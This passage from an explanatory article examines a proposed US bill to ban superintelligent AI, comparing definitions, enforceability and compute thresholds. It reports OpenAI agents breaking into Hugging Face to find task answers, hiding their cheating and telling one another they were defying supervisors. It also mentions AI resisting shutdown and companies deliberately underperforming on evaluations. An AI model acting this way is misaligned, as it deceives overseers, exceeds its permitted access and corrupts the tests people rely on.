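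2. It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The Act would permanently ban the development and deployment of such systems. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company.

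The first test is much less demanding than Bostrom's definition. It includes systems that only match people, while Bostrom's requires greatly exceeding them, and it covers "a broad range" of domains rather than "virtually all". It is closer to what Genewein and colleagues call AGI. The imaginary all-round specialist, who is as good as a competent professional in every field, would be illegal under this test but would not be a superintelligence as Bostrom's chapter 3 defines it.

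It matters whether the threshold is "match or exceed" or only "exceed". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill unveiled on 23 September as covering AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also uses "exceeds". Either the sponsors raised the threshold after their summary or the journalists shortened the wording. Even the higher threshold doesn't require a system to exceed people by much.

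The words about easy modification are useful because a company might train a model to refuse requests for hacking, and a customer might then remove the refusals in an afternoon with a little extra training. A law based only on the model's behavior on the day of its release would miss this. But the wording could also cover a system that becomes broadly capable only when someone connects it to better software, and the summary doesn't define how much effort counts as easy.

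#### Would the Act ban today's AI?

Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

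The argument is strongest for deception. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited the break-in at Hugging Face by more than a thousand OpenAI agents, which were looking for the answers to their assignment. The agents also tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were going against what their supervisors had asked. If that was deception, and it is hard to call it anything else, the models had the trait before the bill existed.

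The other two traits depend more on interpretation. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because the company couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Nobody showed that the model could do this, and the amount of help matters, since a chemistry textbook also provides some. "Modify its own functions" might mean retraining itself, which would alarm almost anyone, or saving a note that a user prefers short answers, which a cheap assistant can do.

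The main definition has a similar problem. The hypothetical AI in the earlier table outperformed experts in six of ten task families. That is far short of "virtually all domains", but six unrelated fields could easily count as "a broad range". The prosecution's case would be stronger if the court compared the AI with ordinary people instead of experts. Prosecutors could also cite Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence.

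Criminal laws in the United States also have to give people fair notice of what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because judges had to imagine a typical version of a crime and then guess whether it was risky enough. The court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. So a vague word does not by itself make the Act unconstitutional. A court would be judging a real system, and the new department could publish tests in advance. Without such tests, a developer would have trouble knowing whether it was about to commit a crime, especially since it can't measure a model's abilities until the model is at least partly trained.

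Sanders and Casar don't appear to have answered Reason directly. Casar had said on 23 September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. That answers a different objection, because a bill could allow spam filters and still ban every leading chatbot. A narrower ban, for example on AI that builds better AI, would avoid much of the criticism. But it would not cover systems that became dangerous in some other way.

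The sponsors could also say that the breadth is deliberate. A ban that applied only once a system greatly exceeded humanity might come too late to enforce, as happens with the fictional AI Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. For the same reason, governments control some of the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, but they usually let companies buy them under supervision because many have legitimate uses. An AI that can deceive people may also have legitimate uses, such as diagnosing illnesses.

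The summary contains the beginnings of such an approach. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of superintelligence itself. If the Act treated the precursor traits as faults to repair, it would be much less drastic than Reason's headline suggests. But current methods may be unable to remove a model's broad ability to deceive without also damaging its ability to write fiction or negotiate.

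Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, shares the sponsors' worries and praised them for taking superintelligence seriously, but he called for "a more measured approach". Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Comparator | Margin | Breadth | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, chapter 2 | Humans, unspecified | Greatly exceeds | Virtually all domains of interest | Nobody named |
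| Bostrom, chapter 3 | Best current human minds | Greatly outperforms | Many very general domains | Nobody named |
| Executive order | None | None | Any machine prediction, recommendation or decision | Each federal agency |
| 2025 statement | All humans | Significantly outperforms | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Nobody named |
| Ban Act, first test | Humans, unspecified | Matches or exceeds | A broad range of domains or tasks | New federal department |
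| Ban Act, second test | Humanity or the US government | Enough to disempower it | Whatever a takeover requires | New federal department |
| Lieu | Not stated | Close to the "high bar", or at it | Not stated | Members of Congress |

These differences change which systems count. The next table shows the Act's first test in the summary's wording and in journalists' wording.

| System | Order | Act, "match or exceed" | Act, "exceeds" | 2025 statement | Bostrom, chapter 3 |
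|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot program | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Best public models of late 2026 | Yes | Probably | Arguable | No | No |
| Competent specialist in every field | Yes | Yes | Depends which humans | No | No |
| Far better than the best person in every field | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A regulator could apply the order's definition now, because an official needs to know only roughly what a program does, and few cases would be difficult. But the definition cannot help find dangerous systems, because it treats the first and last rows of the table alike. Congress wrote it to define AI in laws about research funding, and it works for that purpose.

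Bostrom's definition and the 2025 statement describe systems that would plainly deserve a government's attention, but an official couldn't use either one to inspect a company without first choosing the domains, the people to compare the system with, and how far it must outperform them. Most of the resulting definition would be the regulator's own work. Bostrom was writing a book about what might happen, so he had no need to make his definition enforceable.

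The Act's first test is somewhat easier to use because it names a department that could make those choices. The department might list 50 kinds of work, compare each system with experienced professionals, and count a match on 35 kinds as a broad range. Companies would then know the threshold, and because the 35th match could mean dissolution, they would have a strong reason to do badly on purpose at a few of the tests.

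The second test addresses the danger most directly and doesn't require a definition of intelligence. But a regulator can't safely let a system try to overthrow the government to find out whether it could. Officials would have to infer the answer from narrower abilities such as hacking and persuasion. Their inference would also depend on how well the government could defend itself, so a change in the country's computer security could make a system legal or illegal.

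The precursor traits are the easiest part of the Act to turn into tests, once someone sets thresholds for them. For instance, the department could give a system 1,000 tasks that it could complete only by cheating, and ban its release if it cheated and hid it more than five times. People would argue about the limit of five, but a company and an inspector who ran the test would usually get similar results.

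Other laws avoid the problem by looking at how a company made a system. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises a bill from Senator Josh Hawley that picks out advanced AI by its training and tells the Department of Energy to test it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate the number beforehand with a rule of thumb:

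$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A model with 500 billion of them that trained on 40 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the law would cover it. With 30 trillion tokens it would need 9 × 10²⁵, and the law would not apply. Nobody thinks that difference separates a dangerous model from a harmless one, and any fixed threshold becomes less informative every year as training methods improve. But the developer would know before training whether the law covered its model, which it could not know under any definition of superintelligence in the table.

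Three bills that members of Congress were promoting in early December 2026 rely on testing. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. A regulator could do all of this without deciding whether a model was superintelligent.
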